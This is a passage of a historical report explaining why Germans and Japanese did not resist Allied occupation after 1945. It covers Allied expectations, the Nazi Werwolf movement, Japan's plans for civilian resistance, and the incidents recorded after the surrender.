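# Why Germans and Japanese did not resist Allied occupation after 1945

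## Background: the surrenders, the occupations and the resistance that was expected

Germany surrendered to the Allies in May 1945 and Japan in August. Allied armies then occupied both countries, Japan for almost seven years and western Germany for ten. In the last months of the war, both governments had called on civilians as well as soldiers to fight to the end, and Allied staffs had prepared for guerrillas. Individuals and small gangs attacked occupation soldiers, and in Germany also the local people who worked for them, but nobody managed to keep up an armed campaign in either country.

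That outcome needs explaining, because occupations often go badly. In *Occupational Hazards*, a study of twenty-four military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, Edelstein (2004) found that more failed than succeeded, and attributed the results in Germany and Japan to unusual geopolitical circumstances. Other writers credit the scale of the defeat, the orders to surrender, the occupiers' military force or the food they supplied.

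### From Aachen to the end of the occupations

The occupation of Germany began well before the war ended. On 11 September 1944 seven American soldiers crossed the Our River into Germany. According to *Covert Legions*, the U.S. Army's history of its intelligence work in Germany, the first person they met was a farmer, who gave them directions to the nearest fortifications. They counted twenty pillboxes, all unmanned. Aachen, the first large German city to fall, held out through three weeks of house-to-house fighting, and American military government officers moved in the day after it surrendered. By May 1945 some Germans had lived under American rule for more than six months.

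Allied troops never fought on Japan's four main islands. The occupation did not begin until two weeks after Japan announced its surrender, according to the National WWII Museum's *Occupying Germany and Japan*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1943 | Roosevelt announces the demand for unconditional surrender at Casablanca |
| 11 September 1944 | First American patrol enters Germany |
| 21 October 1944 | Aachen surrenders |
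| 8 May 1945 | Germany's armed forces surrender |
| 23 May 1945 | The Allies arrest the Flensburg government, the short-lived cabinet of Hitler's named successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz |
| 5 June 1945 | The four Allied powers assume supreme authority in Germany |
| 26 July 1945 | The Potsdam Declaration calls on Japan to surrender |
| 6–9 August 1945 | American atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki; the Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
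| 15 August 1945 | The emperor announces Japan's surrender by radio |
| 30 August 1945 | General Douglas MacArthur lands at Atsugi airfield |
| 2 September 1945 | Japan signs the surrender aboard the battleship *Missouri* |
| 1949 | West Germany and East Germany become separate states; the Western powers keep reserved rights in the West |
| 28 April 1952 | The peace treaty takes effect and the occupation of Japan ends |
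| 5 May 1955 | The occupation regime in West Germany ends |

The Allies organised the occupations of Germany and Japan differently. They divided Germany into four zones: American in the south, British in the north-west, French in the south-west and Soviet in the east. Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone, was also split four ways. An Allied Control Council was supposed to govern the whole country, but relations among its members began to break down in 1946. There was no national German government under the Council.

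The Americans did not want to repeat this in Japan. President Truman appointed MacArthur Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, or SCAP, a name soon used for his headquarters too. He did the job from Manila for the first two weeks, according to the Naval Historical Center's *General MacArthur Arrives at Atsugi, 30 August 1945*. *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter in the army's account of MacArthur's campaigns, gives the wish to avoid national zones as a reason for a single strong administration. His staff also planned to govern through the existing Japanese state, since removing it would have required many more soldiers. *Occupation Gamble*, a newspaper report of September 1945, estimated that the alternative would take several million troops, compared with 200,000 once Japan had disarmed.

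### Occupation, insurgency, surrender

Edelstein defines a military occupation as a state's temporary control of foreign territory without a claim to permanent sovereignty. The occupier must intend from the start to leave, though it need not set a date. This definition excludes annexation, so this report does not cover the German lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, which Poland and the Soviet Union absorbed and from which most Germans fled or were expelled.

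An insurgency is organised, sustained armed resistance by irregular fighters. A sniper, a gang of black marketeers with pistols or a crowd demanding bread is not an insurgency.

Unconditional surrender means that no negotiated terms bind the victor. Germany's surrender clearly fits that definition, but Japan's is arguable. The Potsdam Declaration contained terms, and on 10 August 1945 the Japanese government accepted them on the understanding that the emperor would keep his prerogatives as sovereign ruler. The American reply placed the emperor and the government under the Supreme Commander and left Japan's final form of government to the Japanese people. Trevett, a lieutenant colonel writing for Warfare History Network, concludes that the surrender was not unconditional, because the emperor stayed. In *Proposed Program for Japan*, a memorandum to Truman of 2 July 1945, the American Secretary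 of War, Henry Stimson, had written of securing "the equivalent of an unconditional surrender", which is probably the fairest description of what the Allies got.

Arguments about whether the Germans "resisted" often treat fighting behind the lines during the war, violence after the surrender, and political opposition to the occupiers as the same thing. The Werwolf was a wartime Nazi programme for sabotage and killing behind Allied lines. Its best-known victim, the American-appointed mayor of Aachen, died in March 1945, six weeks before the surrender. In *The Last Ditch*, a history of the movement, Biddiscombe concludes that no part of it aimed mainly to influence events after Germany capitulated, though a few sections made late plans to survive. The Werwolf's disappearance in May 1945 therefore does not show that the Allies beat a postwar insurgency, since hardly anyone had prepared one.

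There was still violence after the surrender. Biddiscombe disputed an older orthodoxy that Nazi partisan warfare had not existed, and he lists cut telephone lines, sniping, arson and a handful of killings in the first years of the occupation. Political opposition was far more common than violence, and people could resent the occupiers without attacking them. In February 1946 a British political adviser in Germany, whom the National WWII Museum quotes, reported strong resentment of the Americans, "if not hate", among nearly all classes.

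### What the Allies expected

Allied forecasts for Germany varied. *Planning the Peace* (McCreedy, 1995) traces the occupation plans back to May 1943, when a small British-led staff in London began planning for the possibility that Germany would collapse as suddenly as it had in 1918. Their first full plan amounted to an unopposed march into the country by twenty-five divisions. By August 1944 the estimate had grown to nearly forty. The intelligence estimate behind the final plan, Eclipse, issued that November, was that German commanders would surrender piecemeal. It proved fairly accurate by the following April, when the population seemed "physically and spiritually exhausted".

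Allied officials then grew more worried about resistance. American counterintelligence had picked up hints of a Nazi underground since early 1944, mostly from prisoners repeating hearsay; one report described 200,000 members spread across Europe and South America. In March 1945 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime spy agency, called the likelihood of postwar subversion "not debatable", and the army's intelligence chief agreed. Guerrillas had fought the Germans all over occupied Europe, and *Covert Legions* judges that the Allies would have been unwise to rule out a Nazi imitation. *Combatting the Guerrilla*, a pamphlet for Allied troops, warned that underground activity might increase as the occupation neared completion, since the Nazis had experience fighting guerrillas and had had time to prepare. Commanders told American soldiers to keep their weapons with them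 even off duty.

The most famous of these fears concerned an Alpine stronghold, the "National Redoubt". In August 1944 Allen Dulles, the OSS man in Switzerland, cabled Washington that a million German troops in the mountains could hold out for six to twelve months. He was using a cipher that the British had told him was compromised. An SS intelligence officer near the Swiss border obtained an American report about such a fortress, probably from one of Dulles's cables, and passed it up the Nazi hierarchy. Hitler had no plan for a last stand in the Alps, but SS intelligence saw that the Americans might take the idea seriously and began feeding OSS agents stories about the preparations. Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry planted more stories in the press, and the Americans thus received what looked like confirmation of their own speculation.

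By late March 1945, intelligence officers of the U.S. Seventh Army were reporting provisions for 100,000 men and eighty elite units in the mountains. When American troops arrived in early May, they met little resistance and found few fortifications.

According to the army's official campaign history, most Allied intelligence officers doubted that a well-fortified redoubt existed. *Covert Legions* adds that some may have played up the reports to win British consent for a southward advance that General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had already ordered. According to McCreedy, the rumours still had some effect, as the Allies strengthened counterintelligence and sent troops to seal off the Bavarian Alps. The alarming estimates are therefore reasonable evidence that the Allies took precautions, but weaker evidence that informed people thought a long guerrilla war was the most likely outcome.

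The forecasts for Japan were grimmer and more uniform. U.S. Army Forces in the Pacific's *“Downfall” Strategic Plan for Operations in the Japanese Archipelago* (1945), dated 28 May, assumed that the invaders would face both the Japanese armed forces and "a fanatically hostile population". The planners wanted fourteen to seventeen divisions for the southern island of Kyushu, then twenty-five more to start the attack on the Tokyo region, with further operations until organised resistance stopped. They had grounds for expecting such resistance. *Downfall*, the army's later account of the invasion planning, describes a Japanese plan of 8 April for a decisive battle on the home islands that would draw on every part of national life.

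Stimson expected the fighting to be more bitter than in Germany if the Americans landed in Japan by force. He thought that the terrain favoured defenders and that an invasion would unite the population in hatred. Two weeks later, in *The Conduct of the War with Japan* (1945), he again predicted that Japanese soldiers would mount a suicidal defence of the homeland. But he also thought the Japanese were quite capable of seeing that a fight to the finish was folly if they were warned before the landing, and he urged Truman to issue a warning.

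The prediction of mass resistance in Japan assumed that foreign troops would have to fight their way ashore against a government still ordering its people to fight, which never happened. American officers had a separate plan for a peaceful entry, Blacklist, which called for twenty-two divisions to occupy Japan and Korea in stages. MacArthur had a much narrower worry about that kind of entry, that a weak landing force might tempt "dissident Japanese elements" to start trouble. The Allies did fight their way into Germany, town by town, and could watch how civilians behaved behind the front, so the quiet there disproved a forecast of resistance. Because the main forecast for Japan was never tested, the question there is why people who might well have fought in July did not fight in September.

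### Explaining something that did not happen

Five explanations recur in the literature:

- Defeat had been so complete, and people were so worn out, that few had the means or the will to go on.
- Authorities whom soldiers and civilians recognised ordered them to stop, and they obeyed.
- The occupiers had overwhelming force and a visible readiness to punish, so resistance looked hopeless.
- People accepted the Western armies as protection against the Soviet Union, and believed the promise that they would regain self-government.
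- The occupiers brought food and later economic aid, which gave hungry people a reason to leave them in peace.

All five possible causes were present to some degree in both countries, so historians cannot tell from the outcome alone which of them produced it. More than one may also have been enough. Suppose exhaustion by itself would have kept Germany quiet, and so would fear of the occupying armies. A historian who asks whether there would have been an insurgency without one of them would then answer no in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

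The absence of resistance also left few records. An uprising produces leaders, manifestos and interrogations in which rebels give their reasons, but a man who thought about blowing up a railway bridge in 1945 and went home instead usually left no record of whether he was frightened, hungry, obedient or content. Hindsight makes the lack of resistance even harder to explain. Willard-Foster (2009) argues in *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* that scholars and politicians who admire the peaceful outcome often overlook the first period of occupation, when latent violence was prominent and the Americans were willing to use coercion.

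Edelstein looked beyond Germany and Japan because he insists that a valid study of occupations must include failures as well as successes. But he asks a slightly different question, whether the occupier secured its interests at an acceptable cost, and an occupation can fail by that measure without armed resistance.

Evidence from within the two countries can also help test explanations for the lack of resistance. Timing is the simplest test, since nothing that arrived in 1948 can explain why there was so little resistance in 1945. There were also important differences between the countries, as Japan kept its emperor and a working government, while Germany lost its last government within weeks of the surrender. Within Germany, four armies each ran a zone, and some were much harsher than others.

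The list may omit one cause, which is that no friendly army was on its way to Germany or Japan in the summer of 1945. French or Yugoslav partisans could hope for the Allied and Soviet armies. Biddiscombe points out that even the most celebrated resistance movements in Nazi-occupied Europe did not seriously undermine the Germans until those armies had begun to push them back.

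## The Werwolf plan and the violence it produced

German officials began discussing a guerrilla organisation in 1943, and the SS set one up in September 1944, the month the first American patrol crossed the border. Small teams would hide while the front passed over them, then attack railways and supply dumps behind the enemy's lines. The Nazi leaders wanted to gain time and did not expect to win the war this way. They hoped that the alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union would break up and Germany could get a political settlement. According to EHRI's *Werwolf*, an entry in an online guide to Holocaust archives, the delay was also supposed to leave time for new "wonder weapons". The plan depended on a German army still fighting at the front.

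### Prützmann's organisation

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, gave the job to Hans-Adolf Prützmann, a forty-three-year-old SS general. Prützmann looked qualified because he had commanded the SS and police in Ukraine and southern Russia, with the savagery the post involved, and had negotiated with Ukrainian nationalist guerrillas to bring them over to the German side. Biddiscombe describes him as witty, intelligent, conceited and inattentive to his work. He had a staff of two hundred and a private train, and he liked to show off secret sabotage equipment to his acquaintances.

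The Werwolf stood outside the army's chain of command. Himmler ran it through his regional police chiefs, each of whom appointed an officer to recruit, train and deploy the local guerrillas. The guerrillas worked in cells of four to six. Six to ten cells made up a sector, and six to eight sectors made up a larger district. Each member carried small arms, grenades and fifteen to twenty pounds of explosive, often in a kit that looked like a lunch box. The organisers hid ammunition in advance and prepared living quarters in caves, unused mineshafts and derelict factories. In the woods of the northern Rhineland, miners on loan from a Ruhr coal company dug about thirty bunkers. The cells had orders to cut supply lines, kill collaborators, spread propaganda and get agents into the offices of the Allied military government. The SS expected army stragglers and loyal Nazis to gather around them.

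Prützmann took recruits from wherever he could get them. SS recruiters toured party and Hitler Youth offices, and the army released some men. The security police supplied the most willing volunteers, because many Gestapo men had done things that made surrender unbearable to them. Biddiscombe writes that for these men the Werwolf was another way of committing suicide. The Hitler Youth had its own guerrilla branch and schools, and kept running them after nominally joining Prützmann's command around New Year 1945.

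The Werwolf never had enough recruits. Total membership probably did not exceed several thousand, and recruiters resorted to conscripting older men and misleading younger ones about the work. Some deserted when they learned that they would have to cross enemy lines in civilian clothes or carry a poison capsule. Himmler threatened to send those who dropped out to a concentration camp.

Courses lasted between five days and five weeks and covered sabotage, Morse code, radio, reconnaissance and assassination, using translated Soviet partisan manuals as textbooks. Many instructors came from the commando units of Otto Skorzeny, the SS officer famous for rescuing Mussolini in 1943. They usually taught only the cell leaders, and other recruits received less training. In one Sudeten town, an anti-aircraft auxiliary was halfway through teaching a course to a group of young girls when she realised,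 to her horror, that they were a Werwolf unit.

In the west this effort produced very little. When Allied troops overran the Rhineland bunkers, the guerrillas surrendered or slipped away, hoping to return to civilian life. The Werwolf was more active on the Eastern Front, where the Soviets reported overrunning many saboteurs and met snipers and arsonists in captured cities. There was also hard fighting in the Harz mountains in central Germany, where six hundred Hitler Youth under disabled SS sergeants helped defend the area in April 1945. Ambushes and sabotage continued there for at least a month after the Americans had formally cleared the area.

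### Aachen and the murder of "defeatists"

In October 1944 Himmler forbade German officials in occupied territory to perform any service for the enemy beyond essential administration and welfare. Secret orders to Karl Gutenberger, the police chief for the northern Rhineland, authorised the Werwolf to kill "traitors" behind the American front. Himmler and Goebbels chose Franz Oppenhoff, the American-appointed mayor of Aachen, as the first victim.

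Nobody seems to have wanted the job of killing Oppenhoff. Skorzeny's commandos refused it, saying that a murder inside Germany was the Werwolf's responsibility, and Gutenberger kept postponing it. Prützmann finally got the operation under way by persuading the air force to lend a captured American B-17 bomber, which dropped a small team into woods on the Dutch side of the border on 20 March 1945. The team killed a Dutch border guard almost at once, walked to Aachen, found Oppenhoff's house and shot him in the head on 25 March. Four days later the German news agency announced that a "Court of Honour" had tried and condemned him, although there had been no trial. Goebbels was furious when the Reich press chief tried to cut the invented court from the announcement.

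The Allies had already struggled to find anyone willing to be mayor of Aachen, and Oppenhoff's murder made such posts harder to fill, both in the Rhineland and in newly captured towns farther east. The murder also frightened mayors on the German side of the front. Karl Strölin of Stuttgart complained to his regional police chief that officials who stayed at their posts might face both Allied reprisals for Werwolf attacks and attacks by the Werwolf itself.

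Strölin had reason to worry. Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi Party's central office, thought the SS was neglecting the Werwolf, and by March he was deeply involved in it himself. He put Hans Dotzler, a Bavarian poultry farmer and party official, in charge of a political section and ordered the party's regional chiefs to find recruits. Squads using the Werwolf name then hunted down deserters, political suspects, and mayors and civil servants who were preparing for life after the Allies arrived, and left warning notes on the bodies. Biddiscombe sees Bormann's influence in these attacks. Party men committed some of the murders around Braunschweig. Biddiscombe estimates that the Werwolf killed scores of "defeatists" and collaborators.

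This campaign increased public hatred of the regime. Workers sometimes fought the demolition squads that came to blow up their factories under Hitler's "scorched earth" orders. In a few places officials disbanded Hitler Youth guerrilla bands or ran them out of town, and members of one local anti-Nazi committee killed a regional Werwolf chief. Armaments minister Albert Speer, who opposed the demolitions, formed a bodyguard against Nazi assassins. He later told the Allies that the Werwolf had been directed more against people like him than against the Americans.

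### Werwolf radio

Goebbels wanted to run the Werwolf himself, and in late March Hitler gave him control of its propaganda. On Easter Sunday, 1 April, a new radio station went on the air, supposedly as the voice of a German freedom movement transmitting from behind Allied lines. The transmitter was actually at Königs Wusterhausen, south-east of Berlin. Between popular songs, the station broadcast death threats against named collaborators and mostly far-fetched reports of sabotage. Goebbels dictated many of these reports himself, and when he ran out of ideas he walked the corridors of his ministry asking his assistants for more. One broadcast credited Werwolf commandos with blowing up part of the Leuna synthetic petrol works, most of which Allied bombers had already flattened.

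Prützmann, who had planned a secret organisation, burst into Goebbels's office to protest, without success. "The enemy should know precisely what we are planning and doing," Goebbels wrote in his diary. On 4 April the ministry circulated a memorandum that classed every "activist fighter" in Germany, in occupied territory or not, as a Werwolf. The name now covered Prützmann's saboteurs, Bormann's killers and any teenager who cut a telephone wire. Some teenagers did respond, and local gangs took up the name. A few were still committing minor sabotage in 1947, but hardly any of the gangs had ever had contact with Prützmann's headquarters.

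Prützmann was helping the party chief of Hamburg seek a truce with the British when Hitler died. In early May Dönitz told him that the Werwolf must stop. The British captured Prützmann soon afterwards, and he killed himself with the same kind of poison capsule that the Werwolf gave its recruits.

### Attacks after the surrender

A few groups fought on for days or weeks. About three hundred SS men and Werwolf members held out in the Segeberg Forest in northern Germany until British troops sealed it off and the German high command sent one of its own parachute divisions to clear it. Seventy-five people from Prützmann's headquarters, who had gone south without him, set out to destroy a captured rocket facility in Bavaria, but American forces fired on the unit and scattered it on the way.

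The attacks of the following years were smaller. Resisters stretched wires across roads at neck height to catch soldiers in open vehicles. They assaulted women who went out with Allied troops, mostly from the autumn of 1945, when the armies lifted their bans on fraternising. They set bombs or fires at military government buildings, denazification courts and Communist meeting halls. By 1946–47, according to Biddiscombe, veterans of the SS, the Hitler Youth and the party's storm troopers had built organised groups in all four zones. These groups came closer to an insurgency than anything else in occupied Germany, but they did not mount a sustained armed campaign. Canadian Book Review Annual's review of Biddiscombe's 1998 book *Werwolf!* rates the movement's influence on postwar events as minimal.

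The most famous death of these years was that of Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist and denazification official, ambushed on the autobahn near Munich on 28 August 1946. Biddiscombe counts it among several "mysterious" killings that resembled those of the Vehme, the medieval secret courts whose rituals right-wing assassins had revived in the 1920s. A resemblance in method is weak evidence, and who killed Hartshorne and why remains disputed. General Nikolai Berzarin, the Soviet commandant of Berlin, died in a motorcycle accident in June 1945, though Biddiscombe thought Werwolf assassins might have killed him. In a country full of weapons, wrecked vehicles and unexploded bombs, many violent deaths could look like the work of a resistance movement.

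### How many people died

In his 1990 thesis, Biddiscombe estimated at least a thousand dead, though he had just written that the toll must run into the thousands. He later put the toll at 3,000 to 5,000. Both estimates include people whom the Werwolf killed and people whom Allied, Soviet or local forces killed in reprisal for real or supposed Werwolf attacks.

Reprisals make up a large part of the total. In July 1945 an ammunition dump exploded at Aussig, a mainly German town in Czechoslovakia. Czech security forces blamed the Werwolf, though sabotage was never proven, and killed German townspeople. Biddiscombe cites estimates of 400 to 2,000 deaths, the highest of which exceeds his minimum for the whole movement.

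Poisoned drink accounts for many of the other deaths. Prützmann's staff had tested ways of adding methyl alcohol to liquor that enemy soldiers were likely to find. Biddiscombe attributes hundreds of Allied deaths to this scheme and thinks Soviet losses were even higher, which would make it the deadliest thing the Werwolf did. But methyl alcohol is also a common industrial spirit, and soldiers looking for a drink could have poisoned themselves with it by accident.

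American forces, by contrast, recorded no combat deaths in Germany after the surrender. The two figures are compatible because Biddiscombe begins counting in 1944, covers eastern Europe as well as Germany, and includes poisonings, reprisals and Germans killed by other Germans. His range of 3,000 to 5,000 is therefore not a measure of Allied deaths during the occupation of Germany. Organised German attacks probably killed very few Allied soldiers after May 1945, at least in the western zones.

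### Was the Werwolf a myth?

Oppenhoff's murder and the railway lines that Hitler Youth guerrillas blew up in the Hunsrück hills disprove one historian's claim that Germany "did not produce a single saboteur". That claim reflected an older view, which Biddiscombe disputed, that the Werwolf was little more than propaganda. The older view was partly right, because Goebbels invented most of what the public heard about the Werwolf in April 1945.

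Biddiscombe argues that the surviving records understate the violence. The organisers destroyed most of their files during the retreat. Prisoners had good reason to deny murder and sabotage, and the Rhineland police chief admitted only some of his part in the Oppenhoff killing, after what the British called "intensive interrogation". Allied censors restricted press reports about the Werwolf until September 1945 because they feared publicity would win it recruits. Regimental histories mention incidents that apparently never reached the intelligence staffs at higher headquarters. Those staffs also tended to attribute sniping behind the front to bypassed German soldiers rather than to the Werwolf.

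Biddiscombe concludes that the known incidents are only a small part of the total. He may well be right about isolated attacks, since a busy army can easily fail to report a cut cable or a shot in the dark, but it could hardly have overlooked a sustained campaign against its own soldiers. Some reports may also exaggerate the violence. The Polish and Czech governments publicised Werwolf outrages partly to justify expelling their German populations, and Biddiscombe treats those reports with caution. The argument revived in 2003, when American officials compared the insurgents in Iraq to the Werwolf. The Werwolf was probably a real organisation that killed people, mainly while the war was still on, and left behind scattered violence after the surrender.

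### Why the organisation failed

Prützmann had almost no resources of his own. According to an army document, the Werwolf had no supply organisation and would not get one, so he had to ask his rivals for weapons and explosives when every German force was short of them. Skorzeny told his supply officer to give Prützmann's representatives at most 10 to 20 per cent of his stocks, and then rejected each request that his units complained was exorbitant. In November 1944 Himmler offered Skorzeny control of the whole organisation in front of Prützmann, but Skorzeny declined, saying he had enough to do. From February 1945 army intelligence officers took over many of the cells and used them as scouts.

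Rolf Karbach, a former Hitler Youth leader from the Moselle region, gathered more than seven hundred men outside Prützmann's command, who became some of Germany's most effective guerrillas. They wrecked stretches of railway, a captured munitions plant and an American fuel dump. Local party and police officials grew jealous of his success and smeared him, and he lost his command.

Nazi ideas about morale made planning harder still. Officials regarded preparing for guerrilla war in the interior as defeatist, because it meant admitting that the enemy might get there, so until 1945 they prepared only the border districts. Southern Bavaria, on the edge of the supposed Alpine fortress, got its Werwolf commander on 13 April 1945, and he fled from the Americans on 28 April. In early April the head of SS foreign intelligence showed Himmler a scheme for partisan warfare that could continue after a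 surrender, and Himmler called that defeatist too. Among the senior leaders, only Artur Axmann, the head of the Hitler Youth, worked out a detailed plan for a Germany under occupation. He tried to move 35,000 young partisans into the southern mountains, and part of his network survived into 1946.

The Werwolf also had no foreign government to arm it, as the Allies had armed the French and Yugoslav partisans, and no safe territory once the Allies had occupied the Alps. Some of its best equipment came from British and American parachute drops meant for the Dutch resistance, which the SS had intercepted. Five Werwolf members whom the Czechs captured said they were waiting for American aircraft to bring them arms for a war against the Soviet Union.

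Isolation may well be a cause that the usual explanations omit, but it cannot be sufficient. Nationalist partisans in eastern Europe, some of whom Germany had armed, went on fighting Soviet rule into the late 1940s, long after Germany had lost the ability to supply them. Isolation made a German insurgency much less likely to succeed, but whether people would attempt one anyway depended partly on what they thought they would be fighting for.

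### Why the public rejected it

Bad organisation explains why Prützmann achieved so little before May 1945, but not why other Germans failed to build something better afterwards. Estimates of the hard core who favoured resistance usually ran from 10 to 15 per cent of the population, which would have meant over six million sympathisers in a country of more than sixty million. A guerrilla movement can survive with far fewer, provided that the rest of the population leaves it alone. Most Germans did not leave the resistance alone. They reported saboteurs to the occupiers, and some plundered the Werwolf's supply dumps or revealed their locations.

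Biddiscombe gives five reasons for this rejection: the Werwolf's association with the Nazi Party, the lack of outside help or hope of victory, exhaustion, fear of reprisals, and a widespread belief that partisan warfare was illegitimate.

The Nazi Party had depended on success, and by 1945 it had led the country into ruin. Its officials were often the first to leave a threatened town. Goebbels recognized the problem and kept Hitler's name out of most Werwolf radio broadcasts, which also attacked corrupt party "bosses". The station presented its fighters as local men protecting civilians from brutal soldiers. This appeal might have worked if it had not come from the Nazi government, through a movement that was already murdering German mayors.

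Even those who still believed in Nazism had little hope. German officers had learned to think of guerrillas as support for a regular army, disrupting the enemy so that the army could defeat it. Most Werwolf members shared that view, so they lost their reason for fighting when the army surrendered. Their one remaining hope was a war between the Soviet Union and the West, and there was little reason to think Nazism would survive that either.

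The belief that partisan warfare was illegitimate had grown out of wars in which German soldiers repeatedly faced irregular fighters and despised them as bandits. It was not a fixed national trait, since German irregulars had fought the Poles in Upper Silesia in 1921 and the French and Belgians in the Ruhr soon afterwards. The Nazi government reinforced the prejudice in the autumn of 1944, when it created a mass militia, the Volkssturm, and needed the Allies to treat captured militiamen as lawful soldiers. Its newspapers promised that these men would not fight from "secret and cowardly ambushes", and Bormann sent his regional chiefs summaries of the laws of war. Less than six months later, Werwolf radio opened by declaring that its fighters would ignore those laws. Even the sympathetic listeners it was meant for reacted so badly that the station had to broadcast a long justification within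 four days.

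## Japan's plan for civilian resistance and the incidents after surrender

Prützmann had a few thousand recruits and tried to keep them secret, whereas the Japanese government made fighting the invader a public legal duty for 28 million people. None of them ever had to carry out that duty on Japan's main islands.

### Ketsu-Go

The duty was part of a larger defence plan, Ketsu-Go ("decisive operation"). Imperial General Headquarters, the supreme command of the army and navy, issued orders for it in April 1945. According to *Operation Ketsu-Go*, a study of the plan, suicide aircraft, boats and midget submarines would first attack the American transports at sea. Divisions held back from the shore would then counterattack the troops who landed. Civilians would fight only if the battle on the beaches failed. Guard units and civilian defence units would then gather inland around a core of regular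 soldiers, raid American supplies and wage guerrilla war.

The planners hoped to inflict so many casualties on the invaders that the Americans would negotiate. In July 1945 a staff officer at headquarters reckoned that if Japan were "ready to sacrifice a million men" it could inflict as many casualties on the enemy. American opinion would then turn towards peace, and Japan would get better terms. The Nazi leaders had hoped for a similar bargain from the Werwolf. Such a plan makes sense only while a government is holding out for better terms, so it lost its purpose once Japan had accepted the Potsdam Declaration.

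Former Japanese officers described the preparations, partly from memory, in US Army Japan's *Japanese Monograph No. 45*. In January 1945 headquarters decided to raise about forty new divisions and a second force made up mainly of civilians, "probably poorly armed". People were also scarce, because the food and munitions industries had already taken some 87 per cent of the adult population. Members of the local defence units, who had no military training, would therefore keep their ordinary jobs. The army expected to finish its training and fortifications in October, and the Americans planned to land on 1 November.

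### The Volunteer Fighting Corps

The government enrolled civilians in two stages. On 23 March 1945 the cabinet created a National Volunteer Corps for men up to 65 and women up to 45 who had completed elementary school. Members would fight fires, repair bomb damage, move supplies and grow food. According to JACAR's *公文書に見る戦時と戦後*, an online exhibition of Japanese official documents, the corps absorbed existing state-run mass organisations, but unlike them, it had local units that the army could take command of and turn into fighting units if the situation became urgent.

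The Volunteer Military Service Law of June 1945 gave this second stage its legal basis. Hayashida (2015), in *Women in Combat*, explains that it covered men aged 15 to 60 and women aged 17 to 40, except those already in the forces. The resulting Volunteer Fighting Corps had 28 million members on paper, about eight times the number of regular servicemen defending the home islands. Anyone who failed to report to the local unit faced a fine. Members had no uniform, only a white cloth patch, six centimetres by seven, with the character for "combat" and the wearer's name. If they died in battle, the state would honour them at Yasukuni, the shrine to Japan's war dead, and pay their families a pension.

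The army gave some units rifles but could not arm everyone, so many members would have had to fight with sickles, hatchets, knives and hammers. At an aircraft company in Chiba, east of Tokyo, the men drilled with bamboo spears during their breaks and the women with pole swords. Each was expected to kill ten of the enemy. In the region around Nagoya, every girls' school was to send one teacher and one pupil on a week-long course to learn how to give first aid, hand out boiled rice and throw grenades. The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, thought the spear drill excessive and asked for it to stop. *本土決戦へむけて*, a Japanese paper whose title means "Towards the decisive battle for the homeland", dismisses the preparations as slogans and says nothing was ready.

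The corps may have been meant more to control civilians than to arm them. Hayashida cites two historians of the corps in Aichi prefecture, Koide and Kurahashi, who argue that its main aim was to prevent chaos after a landing and to guide public opinion. Officials feared that mainland civilians would act on their own, as many on Okinawa had done, and hinder the army. They lacked the transport, food and places to send people that they needed to evacuate the likely battlefields, so they tried to put the population there under military discipline. If this reading is right, Japan's leaders seriously doubted that the population would fight as fanatically as the American planners expected.

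### Saipan and Okinawa

The American planners had reasons for their assumption. When American forces captured Saipan, in the Mariana Islands, in July 1944, they watched Japanese families jump from the cliffs at the northern end of the island. Japanese newspapers translated an American magazine's report of the suicides and praised the dead as patriots. Estimates of the number of suicides range from several hundred to several thousand. More than half the civilians on Saipan survived the battle, most of them in American camps, but the survivors made less of an impression on either side than the suicides did.

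On Okinawa, where the main battle lasted from April to June 1945, the Japanese army conscripted more than 20,000 local men as home guards, sent schoolboys into combat and put schoolgirls to work nursing the wounded in caves. American officers treated the campaign as a preview of the invasion of Japan.

Many civilians who died on the two islands did not choose to die. Japanese soldiers shot people who tried to surrender, and on Okinawa they also killed islanders they suspected of spying. On the small nearby island of Tokashiki, the garrison gave villagers hand grenades. About 300 people died there on 28 March 1945. When grenades failed to explode, some men killed their families with clubs, razors and ropes. In 2008 a court in Osaka found that the army had been deeply involved in such deaths, though it could not establish that a particular commander had ordered them.

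Other people killed themselves without a soldier there to force them, often because the army had told them that the Americans would rape and murder them. These deaths are hard to call either willing or coerced. Events in two caves in the village of Yomitan show how much that belief mattered. After the Americans landed on 1 April, more than eighty of the roughly 140 people in Chibichiri cave killed themselves or one another. About a thousand people were hiding nearby in Shimuku cave. Two of them, who had lived in Hawaii, persuaded the others that Americans did not kill civilians, and the whole group came out alive. The people in both caves came from the same district and had grown up with the same teaching about the emperor. At least some of the suicides, then, were driven more by fear of what the Americans would do than by a determination to fight them.

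Hayashida compares more than 120,000 military and civilian casualties on Okinawa with 220,000 civilians under American protection, and concludes that far more people surrendered on their own than faithfully followed the army. The number of survivors is good evidence that most civilians would not fight to the death, but the casualty count is a poor measure of loyalty because shells and bombs killed many people who were only trying to hide.

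### How the plan ended

Local units of the corps could fight only after the army took command of them, which never happened on the main islands. JACAR records that the cabinet dissolved the corps on 21 August 1945, six days after the emperor's broadcast and nine days before MacArthur landed. Its members were neighbours and workmates whom the state had enrolled to resist an invasion, and they had no orders for an occupation.

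The army also had men better suited to underground work. *Statement Concerning Shinozaki* (1947) describes the corps as an auxiliary that would serve behind the armed forces. It distinguishes the corps from a top-secret "Volunteer Guerilla Column" of soldiers in civilian clothes, which dated back to the war in China. Such men could have led a resistance movement after August, but no campaign followed.

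The cabinet's decision explains why the corps disappeared, but not why nobody replaced it in a country full of demobilised soldiers. One possible reason is the emperor's order to surrender, which a few officers tried to prevent by revolt. A lack of weapons is at most part of the reason, because some people hid them. In June 1946 investigators found that an agricultural school in Okayama prefecture had kept four light machine guns, 105 bayonets and 65 rifle barrels. The headmaster, a former army officer, had formed a secret group with some of his teachers and local ex-soldiers to continue military training, but there is no record that it attacked anyone.

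### The recorded incidents

The occupation of Japan met some resistance, although accounts sometimes claim that it met none. *Assaults and Sabotage Against Allied Forces During the Occupation of Japan*, by the Paris physicist Roehner (2007), lists incidents from newspapers and from American and British Commonwealth intelligence reports. It also quotes a count by SCAP's Public Safety Division of offences against the occupation forces. The monthly number fell from 3,800 in April 1946 to 1,700 by November, and the total for the eight months was 21,200.

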